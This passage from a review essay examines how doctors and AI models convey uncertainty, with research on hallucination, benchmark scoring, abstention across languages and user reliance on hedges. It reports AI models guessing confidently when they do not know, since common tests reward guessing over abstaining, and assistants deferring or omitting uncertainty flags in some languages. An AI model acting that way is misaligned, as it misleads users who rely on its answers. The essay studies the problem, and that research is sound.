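Doctors also disagree about how admitting doubt affects trust. In *How and why do doctors communicate diagnostic uncertainty*, some said that being open builds trust, while others feared that patients would doubt their competence. One described how hard it is to keep a patient's confidence after saying "I've no idea what's wrong". Another saw no point in mentioning that a scan can miss a problem, since it would only send the patient home worried. Others feared that if a confident diagnosis turned out to be wrong, the patient would trust them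 less for having hidden their doubt.

These doctors are weighing the embarrassment of admitting ignorance now against the risk of worse embarrassment later, as a theory of face would predict. But they also have motives that have little to do with their own image, such as sparing a patient needless worry, so a confident manner alone does not show that a doctor is saving face.

The review *Diagnostic uncertainty in primary care* describes a British study by Ogden and colleagues, who asked family doctors and patients to rate how 14 expressions of uncertainty would affect a patient's confidence. Eight were actions and six were statements. According to the review, participants were speculating about these effects, and nobody measured what happened in real consultations. People may say they would respect a doctor who admits doubt, then look for a second opinion when their own doctor does it.

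Advisers can also express doubt by giving a range. *A scoping review of practice recommendations for clinicians' communication of uncertainty* describes an experiment in which cancer patients had a more realistic understanding of how much survival times vary when the doctor explicitly discussed the variation. A doctor who says "anything from six months to several years" is still giving an answer, so the experiment is weak evidence of how patients would react to "I don't know". It also measured understanding, which can improve while trust falls.

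Most of this research comes from a few countries. *Communication of Diagnostic Uncertainty in Primary Care*, a systematic review covering 839 doctors and 6,037 patients, drew mainly on studies from the United States (ten) and Britain (four). In one study it covers, patients spoke for longer after a doctor expressed uncertainty, although the association was weak. They might have done so because they felt invited to contribute or because they were worried. Worry might be more common in a society where people expect doctors to have an answer, but a study within one country cannot show this.

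### When a confident adviser is wrong

A listener who learns that an adviser was wrong should consider how sure the adviser sounded. A well-calibrated adviser who says "60%" should be wrong four times in ten, so one such mistake is only weak evidence of poor calibration, while a mistake after "I'm certain" is strong evidence of it.

How much a confident error should lower a listener's trust depends on what the listener expected. Suppose, using invented numbers, that careful advisers are right 99% of the time when they claim to be certain, and bold advisers are right 80% of the time. A listener who thinks the two types are equally common will at first expect a "certain" answer to be right about 90% of the time. After one such answer proves wrong, Bayes' rule puts the chance that the adviser is bold at 95%, and the listener should expect the adviser's next "certain" answer to be right only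 81% of the time. A listener who thinks nine in ten advisers are bold starts at 82% and falls only to 80%.

If people who are used to bold advisers allow for the chance that a confident answer is a guess, they should trust it less at first and lose less trust when it proves wrong. If they instead trust it more at first and lose as much trust as anyone else, that would suggest they don't allow for guesses. An experimenter could distinguish these by asking people in two countries how often advisers claim certainty without good reason, then giving everyone the same confident advice and revealing that it was wrong. The same design would work with an AI adviser.

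Interviews with patients outside Europe and North America show that some lost trust but do not establish why. *A Qualitative Investigation of Factors Affecting Saudi Patients’ Communication Experience* concerns Saudi patients and their foreign doctors. One patient described a doctor who insisted, after a quick examination, that she get up and walk. A later scan showed fractures in three parts of her body. The doctor apologised, but she said she had lost trust because of the inaccurate diagnosis and careless behaviour. Her account includes pain and neglect as well as misplaced confidence. Patients also tended to believe that non-Saudi doctors were poorly qualified and motivated by money, so some may have had little trust in them to begin with.

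## Tests of what AI models say when they do not know, by language

When a tourist asks about a canyon that does not exist, an AI model may describe it anyway, even though the model has no reputation to protect. The best-understood reasons lie in how developers train and score models, and they apply in every language. Models might also guess more readily in some languages than in others. Both points bear on the fourth link of the argument, that assistants answer confidently when they are wrong.

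### Why models guess

Researchers call a plausible false statement by a model a *hallucination*. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, traces hallucinations to both stages of training. In the first stage, *pretraining*, a model learns to reproduce the patterns in a huge collection of text. It can learn spelling from many examples, but birthdays follow no pattern, so knowing a thousand of them does not help it with the next one. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if every statement in the text is true.

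The proof compares producing statements with judging them. Imagine using the model to sort a mixture, half true statements and half false ones. Leaving out some small terms,

share of the model's own statements that are false ≥ 2 × share of the mixture that it sorts wrongly

A model that wrongly sorts 10% of the mixture should therefore produce falsehoods at least 20% of the time. It could avoid this by always replying "I don't know", but then its output would poorly match the text it learned from.

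In the second stage, *post-training*, developers turn the model into an assistant, and they could teach it to abstain. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this, because they give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an abstention. Suppose a model's best guess is 20% likely to be right. On average, the guess earns

0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2 points

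and abstaining earns 0. Over 100 such questions, a model that always guesses gains about 20 points on one that always abstains, and gives about 80 wrong answers along the way. If each wrong answer costs a point, the guess earns

0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.6 points

and the model does better to abstain.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in a test's instructions and deducting *t* / (1 − *t*) points for each error. Guessing then raises the expected score only if the answer is more than *t* likely to be right. A threshold of 50% means a penalty of one point, and a threshold of 90% means a penalty of nine. Some school examinations, including India's JEE, already deduct marks for errors, so students in different countries may learn different lessons about guessing.

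Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used AI tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but might still score "I don't know" below an answer containing hallucinations. They argue for new scoring that would better reward admitting ignorance, but they did not retrain a model under it, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

Human raters may also encourage guessing. Developers often train a model on people's judgments of which of its answers are better, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reports that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. This training could give a model the raters' norm of answering rather than admitting ignorance, which the assistant's users may not share.

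#### The choice inside the model

Before a model writes anything, it scores every possible first word. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared the highest-scoring word that would begin an answer with the highest-scoring word that would begin an abstention. About 98% of the time, the higher of the two matched whether the model went on to answer or abstain.

One study tested ten fairly small models on three sets of questions. Some questions had no definite answer, some came with a text that did not contain the answer, and some required a document that the researchers had removed. In random pairs of one answerable and one unanswerable question, the models leaned more towards answering the answerable one about 81% of the time. They therefore had useful information about which questions they could not answer, but they still leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable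 questions, ranging from 11% for the best model to 41% for the worst.

Nguyen and colleagues traced the choice between answering and abstaining to a small share of each model's components, typically about 5%. Components that promote answering act early, while those that promote abstaining act later and are often too weak to reverse the choice. Strengthening the later components did little to stop the wrong answers, even when the researchers multiplied their effect by a thousand. A small added program that read the same components made the right choice 12 percentage points more often than the models alone.

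These models were much smaller than the leading assistants, but the problem also occurs in larger models. Anthropic found a surprising number of cases in which its Opus 5 model confidently stated an answer it was unsure about.

### How the newest models score

AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, awards a point for each right answer, deducts one for each wrong answer and gives 0 for an abstention, on a scale from −100 to 100. When Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that compares AI models, introduced it in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above 0, so they gave barely more right answers than wrong ones. By December 2026, the top score on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* was 67, from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The improvement is real, since the new version dropped questions that had become too easy and most models score lower on it than on the original.

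Fable 5.2 answered 79% of the questions correctly. Its score of 67 implies that it answered about 12% wrongly and abstained or gave a partial answer on the other 9%. When it gave a full answer, it was right about 87% of the time (79 out of 91). But it gave a wrong answer to 57% of the questions it did not get right (12 out of 21).

Artificial Analysis calls this last figure the *hallucination rate*. It is similar to *g*, the chance that a speaker who does not know will answer anyway. Two versions of Google's Gemini 4 had the lowest rate, at 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model that can surely answer far fewer questions correctly, had the next lowest, at 8%. A model that can answer few questions correctly can therefore still have a low hallucination rate if it abstains often.

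According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, that model abstains less often than Mythos 5 did and gives both more right and more wrong answers, so its net score is about the same. The newer model may be better for a user who can easily check its answers, but the older one may be safer for someone who can't, such as a hiker on a mountain path.

How often a model admits ignorance also depends on the kind of question. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, gives results for a set of hard factual questions and for a 12-language set based on Wikipedia articles that had existed in only one language. On the first set, the model was right 60.1% of the time, unsure 12.9% and wrong 27%. On the second, it was unsure 55.2% of the time and wrong only 12.1%. The hallucination rate, meaning the share of wrong answers among the questions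 it did not answer correctly, was 68% on the first set and 18% on the second. Because the questions differed as well as the languages, the gap cannot be attributed to language alone.

### Knowing less or guessing more?

As with survey respondents, a model that gives more wrong answers in one language may know less in that language, guess more, or both. The invented results below, for one model answering 100 questions in each of three languages, show the difference between knowing less and guessing more.

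| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Hallucination rate | Share of answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language A | 70 | 18 | 12 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Language B | 50 | 30 | 20 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Language C | 50 | 45 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.53 |

Suppose a model can answer fewer questions correctly in language B than in language A, but is no more likely to guess when it lacks the answer. In language C, it lacks as many answers as in B and guesses far more often. A test that counts wrong answers would show a problem in both B and C, but only the model's behavior in C resembles that of a society with a stronger norm of answering. Training the model to abstain more often would mainly help speakers of C, while speakers of B need a model that can answer more questions correctly in their language.

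The hallucination rate can also mislead, because some wrong answers are not guesses and may instead come from misreading the question. Kang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?*, studied models that write out their reasoning before they answer, and found that they reason mainly in English whatever the language of the question. On a set of easier mathematics problems, Qwen3-4B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, was right 96.5% of the time in English and 29.3% in Swahili. When the researchers put an English version of the question at the start of the model's reasoning, its score on the Swahili problems rose to 88.0%.

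Most of the Swahili errors therefore came from the model failing to understand the question. In one case its reasoning included the words "This is confusing", but it then ignored a condition about a bad orange and gave a wrong answer when it could have abstained. Kang and colleagues found that a detector could identify many such failures. Translating only the questions it flagged, about a fifth of the total, raised average accuracy across ten languages from 81.1% to 88.0%.

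*FactNet* (2026) reports how often models refuse and, separately, how often they are wrong when they answer. It divides facts into three tiers by language. GPT-4o refused 2.1% of questions in the first tier and 3.5% in the third, and an older Qwen model showed almost the same rise. But the questions used English labels for every tier, so this small increase is better evidence of how models treat different facts than of how they behave in different languages.

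### Unsolvable problems in English, French and Greek

The best comparison of abstention across languages is *More Capable, Less Faithful* (2026), which uses mathematics problems. Zoumpoulidi, Xiros and Paraskevopoulos translated 313 solvable problems into French and Greek, along with 1,102 versions made unsolvable by removing or contradicting a necessary fact. A problem might give a train's speed and ask how long the journey takes without giving the distance. The solvable problems are equally important because they reveal *false abstentions*, in which a model declares a solvable problem unsolvable.

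The plain prompt told the model to solve the problem step by step. The warning prompt added that the model could say the problem was unsolvable. With the plain prompt, most models rarely abstained, and only two, both Qwen models, abstained on about a quarter of the unsolvable problems. Those two did slightly better in Greek than in English, catching more unsolvable problems and wrongly rejecting fewer solvable ones.

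The warning made every model abstain much more often. The Qwen models and Google's Gemma then abstained on unsolvable problems at similar rates in all three languages, but they wrongly abstained on solvable problems more often in French and Greek than in English. They were therefore worse at telling solvable from unsolvable problems in those two languages. Nothing in these results suggests that the models were more likely to make up an answer in Greek.

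Zoumpoulidi and colleagues also trained a *probe*, a simple program that reads a model's internal activity and predicts whether the problem is solvable. They checked how often the probe's prediction agreed with the verdict in the model's written solution. The table gives the agreement on unsolvable problems. Krikri is a version of Llama-3.1-8B that its developers adapted to Greek.

| Model | English, plain | English, warning | Greek, plain | Greek, warning |
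|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 27.1% | 76.2% | 28.7% | 78.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 48.4% | 77.3% | 53.5% | 83.2% |
| Qwen3-30B | 50.9% | 79.6% | 50.6% | 82.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40.0% | 51.0% | 30.5% | 52.3% |
| Krikri | 37.5% | 41.3% | 27.3% | 55.6% |

Adding one sentence that allowed the model to abstain raised Gemma's agreement by about 50 points in either language, while switching from English to Greek changed it by less than 3 points. The paper's title refers to its finding that the multilingual models solved more problems in English, but their answers reflected their internal signal slightly less faithfully there. The original Llama model showed the opposite pattern overall.

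Adapting a model to a language had a larger effect. With the warning prompt, the original Llama abstained considerably better in English than in French or Greek. Krikri abstained most in Greek, and a French adaptation of a Llama model abstained most in French. But each also rejected many more solvable problems in its new language. Adaptation seems to have made the models more likely to abstain, but not much better at judging when they should.

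A model can notice that a mathematics problem is missing a fact by reading the problem carefully. Careful reading doesn't help when the gap is in the model's own knowledge, such as whether a village festival took place. A model could therefore be good at abstaining in one case and poor at it in the other.

### Wrong output in other languages

Studies that cover more languages mostly count errors. In *A multilingual hallucination benchmark*, Thoresen and Smart (2026) gave five models Wikipedia articles with questions whose answers appeared word for word in the text. A second program marked any part of the model's answer that the article did not support. The table shows the share of answers with at least one unsupported part.

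| Model | English | German | Danish | Icelandic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 7% | 17% | 52% | 60% |
| Qwen3-14B | 2% | 4% | 12% | 26% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 3% | 6% | 13% | 27% |
| Cogito-Qwen-32B | 1% | 6% | 9% | 18% |
| Cogito-Llama-70B | 3% | 6% | 8% | 19% |

All five models did worst in Icelandic, which has far less text available for training than English or German. Larger models had much lower rates than the smallest one, but among the larger models, rates did not consistently fall as size increased.

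These rates are weak evidence of how often models guess when they do not know, because the model was always given the answer and never needed to abstain. Some of the increase may also come from the marking program, which Thoresen and Smart think may raise more false alarms in languages with less training data. Models also split Icelandic words into more pieces than English ones, so the program has more chances to flag an error in the same sentence.

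*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* (2025) found no such pattern when it tested six families of open models in 30 languages on questions that needed long answers. Models produced more false material in languages with plenty of text online, but only because they wrote longer answers in them. Adjusted for length, the rate of hallucination seemed unrelated to how much text a language has online. Both studies could be correct, because taking a short answer from a supplied article is a different task from writing a long answer from memory. Together they are a reason not to assume that a model makes things up more often in every smaller language.

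Mukherjee, Meng and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *Lost in the Tower of Babel*, measured refusals as well as errors. They tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, in 203 languages on tasks such as writing a short story, translating and writing code from instructions. The models had explicit permission to refuse a task if they could not do it reliably. In most cases they still attempted it at least 94% of the time, and often more than 98%, although much of the output was text in the wrong language, bad translation or code that did not work. Only the open models regularly refused to write a story or hold a conversation.

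This is the closest AI tests come to the passer-by who gives directions without knowing the way. A user who asks in a language the model handles badly will usually get a response that looks helpful. But the tasks were not factual questions, and the instructions were machine-translated, so translation errors may explain some of the failures.

Asking a model in advance which languages it supports would not help much. Mukherjee and colleagues asked each model this question in 20 wordings, and Llama 4 Maverick's list ranged from one language to 183.

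### Refusals that are not admissions of ignorance

Counting refusals can give a misleading comparison of how readily a model abstains in different languages. *HealMed* (2026), a medical test in nine languages, is an example. It put 400 open-ended questions in each language to four models, and counted an answer as a refusal only if the model explicitly declined and gave no useful information.

GPT-4o had the highest overall refusal rate, 0.44%, or 16 refusals in 3,600 responses. Fourteen of the 16 were in Swahili (a 1.5% refusal rate) and Zulu (2%), and none were in English. *HealMed* measured refusals because models may decline medical questions for reasons of safety or scope, and it warns that the differences may reflect company policy. The higher rate in Zulu therefore doesn't necessarily show that GPT-4o is more willing to admit ignorance in that language. If a safety filter tuned on English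 misfires more often on Zulu, the refusal rate will rise even though that willingness hasn't changed.

The mistake would also obscure a much larger problem, which is how often models answer poorly in Swahili and Zulu. Across ten models, 10.3% of English answers scored below 3 out of 5, compared with 47.2% in Swahili and 59.7% in Zulu. Even if all eight of GPT-4o's Zulu refusals were honest admissions of ignorance, they would be far fewer than the models' poor answers in Zulu.

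A near-zero refusal rate is just as hard to interpret. Gemini-3-Flash never refused, but it could have said "I'm not certain" in every reply and still had a refusal rate of zero, as long as it added something useful. GPT-5.4 almost never refused either, and there was little need for refusals, since its answers in Thai, Swahili and Zulu scored as well as those in the other six languages (4.35 and 4.31 out of 5). So the difference between languages can be small for the strongest models, and conclusions from weaker models may not apply to them.

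To measure abstention, researchers should record why a model declined to answer. They could also ask it the same question in a form that no safety rule covers, such as a multiple-choice exam question about the same drug. A correct answer would show that the model had not declined out of ignorance.

### Where do a model's answering habits come from?

If writers in one language seldom admit ignorance, a model may learn from their texts to guess more in that language than in others. A model may instead learn a single habit, mostly from English text and from tests that reward guessing, and apply it in every language.

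Several findings suggest that a model has one habit of admitting ignorance across languages. The models that Kang and colleagues studied reason mainly in English. *Analyzing LLMs' Knowledge Boundary Cognition Across Languages* (2025) finds that, across different languages, similar layers of the model hold the signals that distinguish questions it can answer from those it cannot. A simple adjustment, with no further training, transfers the ability to recognise these signals from one language to another. Zoumpoulidi and colleagues' probe likewise worked at least as well when they trained it on all the languages together.

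However, these findings concern whether a model can recognise that it does not know, while a norm governs what it should do next. A model could have one internal signal of ignorance but a different threshold for acting on it in each language. The effect of adapting Llama to French and Greek shows that such thresholds can move separately.

This does not show that the models absorbed French or Greek manners. Abstention rose in both cases, and the extra training may have included examples of cautious assistants. The text that models learn from may also carry little of a culture's norms about answering, including the habit that Collett and O'Shea observed on the street. People who don't know where a hotel is rarely write a web page to say so, whether they live in Tehran or London.

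Models seem to behave differently in different languages. *One Model, Many Personalities*, by the commentator hilaryan, describes research by Anthropic on real conversations in which Claude was rigorous and challenging in English and Russian, deferential and brief in Arabic, and in Indonesian did what the user asked without flagging its uncertainty. Claude may have learned this last habit from Indonesian text. But people may also ask for different things in different languages, and translating a letter involves less uncertainty than making a diagnosis. Asking Claude the same questions in each language would separate these explanations.

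To test the role of training texts, researchers could train one copy of a model on text by Greek writers and another on English text translated into Greek, matched for length and subject. If the two copies then abstained at different rates on the same Greek questions, the difference would probably come from how Greek writers express themselves. If the rates were similar, the texts' origin would matter little, and the raters or the scoring would be more likely sources of any difference between languages. Testing both copies before and after post-training would show whether it erases a difference that the texts created.

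Researchers could also ask finished models about invented things in many languages, as surveys do with people, and check whether models claim to know them more often in the languages of countries where people also do so more often. A match would be suggestive, but it could also arise if those languages had less training text. To avoid this problem, researchers could ask otherwise identical questions in Spanish that name either Mexico or Spain. If the country named changed how often a model abstained, neither its grasp of Spanish nor the difficulty of the questions could be the reason.

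## Experiments on how users rely on confident and hedged AI answers

Unreliable answers from an AI model do less harm if users can tell which answers to check. A hedge such as "I'm not sure, but" is the obvious way to signal this, and researchers have tested such hedges mainly on people reading English.

### What a hedge does in English

People notice how an answer is worded. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) measured how often people relied on answers that opened with different phrases. The rate was 4% for "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". All the rates are multiples of 4%, which suggests that only about 25 people judged each phrase, so small differences between similar phrases mean little.

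A useful hedge must do more than lower reliance, because a user who ignores every answer also misses the correct ones. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people in the United States eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most had help from a fictional search assistant that was right on four questions and wrong on four, and everyone could search the web. One group saw first-person hedges ("I'm not sure, but it seems") on half of the assistant's answers, and another saw impersonal ones ("It's not clear, but"). The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than any other.

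| | Agreed with the assistant | Answered correctly | Willing to use it (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.25 |
| First-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 2.91 |
| Impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.36 |
| No assistant | 58.4% | 74.2% | |

First-person hedges lowered agreement and raised accuracy, but also made people less willing to use the assistant. Impersonal hedges had no statistically significant effect on any of the three.

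Since each question had two possible answers and the assistant was wrong on exactly half of them, the table also shows roughly which answers people stopped accepting:

agreement with wrong answers = agreement − accuracy + 50 points

agreement with right answers = agreement + accuracy − 50 points

When the AI used first-person hedges, participants' agreement with wrong answers fell from about 67% to 52%, while their agreement with right answers stayed high (95% without hedges and 98% with them). These percentages are approximate because they are estimates from a statistical model, but Kim and colleagues' exploratory analysis also attributed participants' gain in accuracy to less overreliance on wrong answers.

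The randomly placed hedges probably helped by prompting people to check the answers. People who saw first-person hedges said they had searched the web for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the others. They were about equally accurate on both kinds, so a few hedges may have made them warier of the assistant in general. People with no assistant, nearly all of whom searched for themselves, still did slightly better.

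Users who can't check an AI's answer can judge it only by how confidently it is worded. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) showed 210 people in Britain recordings of a puzzle game in which a person describes a piece and an AI model picks one. Most participants saw the model's message but not the board, and said whether they would accept the move. The model picked the right piece only 36% of the time.

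| The model's message | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.0% | 78.3% | 1 |
| With a precise description of the piece | 78.6% | 57.1% | 22 |
| Description, with hedges only on wrong moves | 73.7% | 36.4% | 37 |
| Description, with hedges where the model was unsure | 60.1% | 50.2% | 10 |

Hedges that appeared only on wrong moves worked well, but no real assistant could produce them, because the researchers had to look up which moves were wrong. Hedges based on the model's own uncertainty fell on 29 wrong moves and 13 right ones. Participants accepted those 13 right moves 49% of the time, compared with 87% when the same moves came with only a description. They also accepted unhedged wrong moves slightly more often (62%, compared with 56%), perhaps because they took the missing hedge as a sign of confidence. The hedges based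 on the model's uncertainty did not reliably change how well people told right moves from wrong ones.

In English, a hedge can reduce reliance on wrong answers with little effect on reliance on right ones, provided that people can check the answers or that the hedges appear mostly in wrong answers. Otherwise, it tends to reduce reliance on both. Most studies of hedging record only whether people accept an answer. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) points out that this misses smaller changes in how strongly people believe it.

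### The same people in two languages

A hedge that works in English may not work in translation. To study this, Rathi and colleagues measured how models use epistemic markers in five languages, then how bilingual people respond to them.

#### How the models hedged

In the study, GPT-4o and two Llama models answered 7,494 multiple-choice exam questions, with parallel versions in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. Models seldom express certainty or doubt unprompted, so each prompt began with ten worked examples, five confident ("There is no doubt that it is A") and five hedged ("It might be B"). Speakers of each language then rated the certainty of the models' phrases from 1 to 7. Phrases rated 1 or 2 counted as hedges, those rated 6 or 7 as strengtheners, and the rest as moderate.

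In Japanese, 59% of GPT-4o's markers of confidence or doubt were hedges. In Mandarin, 80% were strengtheners, compared with 53% in German and 42% in English. This broadly matches what linguists report about human speakers of these languages. But part of the match may come from the prompts, because speakers of each language had supplied the phrases in the examples.

The percentages also leave out answers in which the model did not follow the examples and used no marker. GPT-4o did this for 71% of the English questions and 77% of the Mandarin ones, but only 23% of the Japanese ones. The striking figure for Mandarin is therefore based on less than a quarter of the model's Mandarin answers.

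#### How people responded

The second half of the study paired English with French, German or Japanese. It left out Mandarin because the models produced too few hedges in that language. For each pair, 45 bilingual people chose whether to rely on AI answers to 30 hard geography questions in each language. They saw only the opening of each answer, such as "It is most likely". In each language, five openings were hedged, five had strengtheners, fifteen had moderate markers and five were plain.

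French markers had about the same effect as English ones. People relied less on answers with strengtheners in German than in English, and they relied more on answers with any of the three kinds of marker in Japanese than in English. Rathi and colleagues say that readers *discount* Japanese hedges, meaning that they ignore the warning and rely on the answer.

#### Working out the risk

The researchers then compared overreliance risk across languages. For GPT-4o, it is the first row of the table multiplied by the second.

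| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People rely on answers with strengtheners | 66.34% | 54.54% | 61.90% | 78.91% |
| GPT-4o is wrong when it uses one | 11.26% | 15.97% | 15.42% | 14.85% |
| Overreliance risk, GPT-4o | 7.47% | 8.71% | 9.55% | 11.72% |
| Overreliance risk, Llama-3.1-8B | 25.20% | 34.19% | 47.53% | 54.95% |

In Japanese, GPT-4o's risk is 78.91% × 14.85% = 11.7%, compared with 7.5% in English. If people had relied on Japanese strengtheners only as often as on English ones, the risk in Japanese would still have been 66.34% × 14.85% = 9.9%, so more than half of the gap comes from the model making more confident mistakes in Japanese. The English reliance rate is an average over all three bilingual groups, so it includes people who speak French or German.

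The calculation doesn't account for how often a model uses strengtheners. Strengtheners made up 42% of GPT-4o's markers in English, so about 3.1% of its marked English answers would be confidently worded, wrong and relied on (42% × 7.47%). In Japanese, hedges made up 59% of the markers, so strengtheners made up at most 41% and the same risk would be at most 4.8%. The Japanese risk would be lower than the English one if strengtheners made up less than about 27% of the Japanese markers.

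A complete estimate would add up the risk for strengtheners, moderate markers, hedges and plain answers:

total risk = sum of (share of answers of that kind × share of those that are wrong × share of those that people rely on)

Plain answers would probably make up most of this sum, because models mostly give plain answers and people rely on them even more than on answers with strengtheners. The calculation also combines errors on exam questions with reliance on answers to geography trivia, and people may trust answers about medicine or law more or less than those.

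#### Why Japanese hedges might count for less

People who hear hedges constantly have good reason to discount them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that speakers know 60% of the answers they give and guess the rest. If they hedge 20% of what they know and 80% of their guesses, they know 27% of the answers they hedge. If they hedge out of politeness, on 70% of what they know and 90% of their guesses, that share rises to 54%. A listener used to polite hedging is right to treat "I think" as a weaker warning. Strengtheners could also be a stronger sign of knowledge where speakers reserve them for what they are surest of, which would fit the higher reliance on Japanese strengtheners.

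But the Japanese hedges may have been milder. The researchers chose the phrases separately for each language from the model's output. GPT-4o's most common Japanese hedges include *X da to omou*, roughly "I think it's X", while its most common English ones include "It might be X" and "There is a possibility that it is X". The German for "I think it is X" counted as moderate. If the five Japanese hedges in the reliance test were like the most common ones, people may have relied on them more because they express more confidence. Rathi and colleagues screened their raters against a common baseline, which reduces this problem. But different people rated each language, so a rating of 2 in Japanese may not mean the same as a 2 in English.

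People may also have learned to discount assistants' hedges. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, found that people adjust how they read an AI's stated confidence as they see which of its answers are right. Someone whose assistant hedges most of its Japanese answers, and is usually right, would soon stop paying attention to the hedges. Ignoring them would do little harm with the models in this study, because GPT-4o was only slightly more accurate when it used strengtheners than when it used other markers, and the Llama models were no more accurate. If this is why people discount hedges, the habit isn't evidence that they carry norms from human conversation over to machines.

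#### How far the result goes

All the participants were bilingual, so the results may not apply to people who read only Japanese. Researchers could separate the effects of language and society by showing the same Japanese text to bilingual people who grew up in Japan and others who grew up in the United States.

Cutting each answer off after the marker may exaggerate the effect of wording. Someone who reads "I think it's Lilongwe" can consider whether Lilongwe sounds right, but someone who reads only "I think it's" has only the wording to judge by. The samples were also small, with each person judging just five hedged openings in each language.

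The error rates are for models released in 2024, and researchers would have to measure them again for current ones. The reliance rates depend less on the model, but people have since had two more years to learn how assistants behave. Nobody seems to have published a replication of the bilingual comparison.

The experiment also tested hedges but not admissions of ignorance. No participant was shown an "I don't know", so people who discount "I think" might still react to "I don't know" as everyone else does.

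### Changing an assistant's manner

Other researchers have changed an assistant's whole manner and compared the effects across countries. Their work is relevant to whether people apply the norms of human conversation to AI assistants, since they might do so more readily if the assistant seems human.

Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, had 1,100 people in ten countries chat with GPT-4o in their own language for about four minutes on everyday subjects such as food. People in Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil gave the model an average score of 3.98 out of 5 for how humanlike it seemed, compared with 3.29 from people in the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea.

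Some of that difference may come from how people in each country use rating scales. Rating scales can also lead people to give answers they would not have volunteered. In the study, 75% of participants rated the chatbot as conscious on a scale, but fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness when they described in their own words what had made it seem human or not.

For the second part, the researchers recruited 2,400 people in the United States, Germany, Japan, India, Egypt and Brazil, and independently varied the chatbot's presentation and sociability. Its presentation was either machine-like or humanlike, with a personal name, an informal tone and an uneven response speed. Its sociability was either factual or warm, with friendly follow-up questions. People who used the most humanlike version rated it 0.39 points more humanlike than those who used the least humanlike one.

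The researchers measured trust with a game. Each participant had 100 points, worth real money, and could send any number to the chatbot. The researchers tripled the points sent, and the chatbot decided how many to return. Participants sent almost exactly the same amount to the most and the least humanlike versions, and further tests ruled out anything larger than a small overall effect.

Humanlike design raised reported trust in Brazil, but in Japan reported trust fell when the chatbot had a humanlike presentation without the extra warmth. Only about 100 people in each country used each version, too few to detect small effects. The researchers also estimated three effects on six outcomes in six countries, and about five of those 108 estimates would look significant by chance even if humanlike design had no effect anywhere. They describe the country results as exploratory, and it would be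 premature to conclude that Japanese users distrust humanlike assistants.

The game also measured whether people expected the chatbot to share money, which is different from whether they believed what it told them. Someone might trust a chatbot to be generous and still check the train times it gives.

#### Email drafts in Japan and the United States

To measure how people use an assistant's text, Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*, asked 86 Japanese and 89 American employees to write three emails to a boss in their own language. The participants wrote the first email alone. For each of the other two, they could start from an AI draft. One draft was direct, and the other was indirect, with more apologies and softer requests. In the emails they wrote alone, the Japanese participants used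 the indirect style more than the Americans did.

The table shows the share of words in the final email that came from the draft.

| | Indirect draft | Direct draft |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese participants | 0.904 | 0.869 |
| American participants | 0.937 | 0.945 |

Japanese participants kept slightly more of a draft when it suited their usual style, by 3.5 percentage points. The difference for Americans was not statistically reliable. Both groups kept most of every kind of draft.

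The two groups differed much more in whether they wanted a draft at all. Among the Japanese, 97% asked for one both times, compared with 64% of the Americans. Some Americans who never asked said they wanted to write what they really felt, or that they didn't trust AI with delicate matters. The main analysis covered only people who asked for both drafts, so the Americans in it were probably keener on AI than those it excluded.

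The study is weak evidence that people rely more on the *facts* in an answer that suits their culture, because people can keep text without deciding whether it is true. An employee who leaves an apology in an email, for example, is judging what the boss would like to read.

It is better evidence that assistants can change how people write. When Japanese participants were given the direct draft, their emails contained 3.7 fewer markers of indirect style per 100 words than the emails they had written alone. Such a shift is almost unavoidable when people keep 87% of a draft written in a style different from their own. If assistants expressed doubt in the same style everywhere, people who send the assistants' drafts might come to express doubt that way too.

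### Should assistants admit ignorance differently in different cultures?

Readers can take different warnings from the same words, as Doupnik and Richter found with accountants, and this is an argument for adapting an assistant's wording. If Japanese readers take "I think" as just politeness, a faithful translation of an English hedge won't warn them. The assistant might need to be more explicit in Japanese and say, for example, "I could not confirm this, so please check it before you travel."

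Adaptation could also make an admission of ignorance easier to accept. Where people feel rebuffed if a question goes unanswered, an assistant could say that it doesn't know and suggest who might know, as a tactful passer-by would. Sakai and colleagues argue more broadly that assistants risk overwriting people's own ways of communicating unless they adapt to them.

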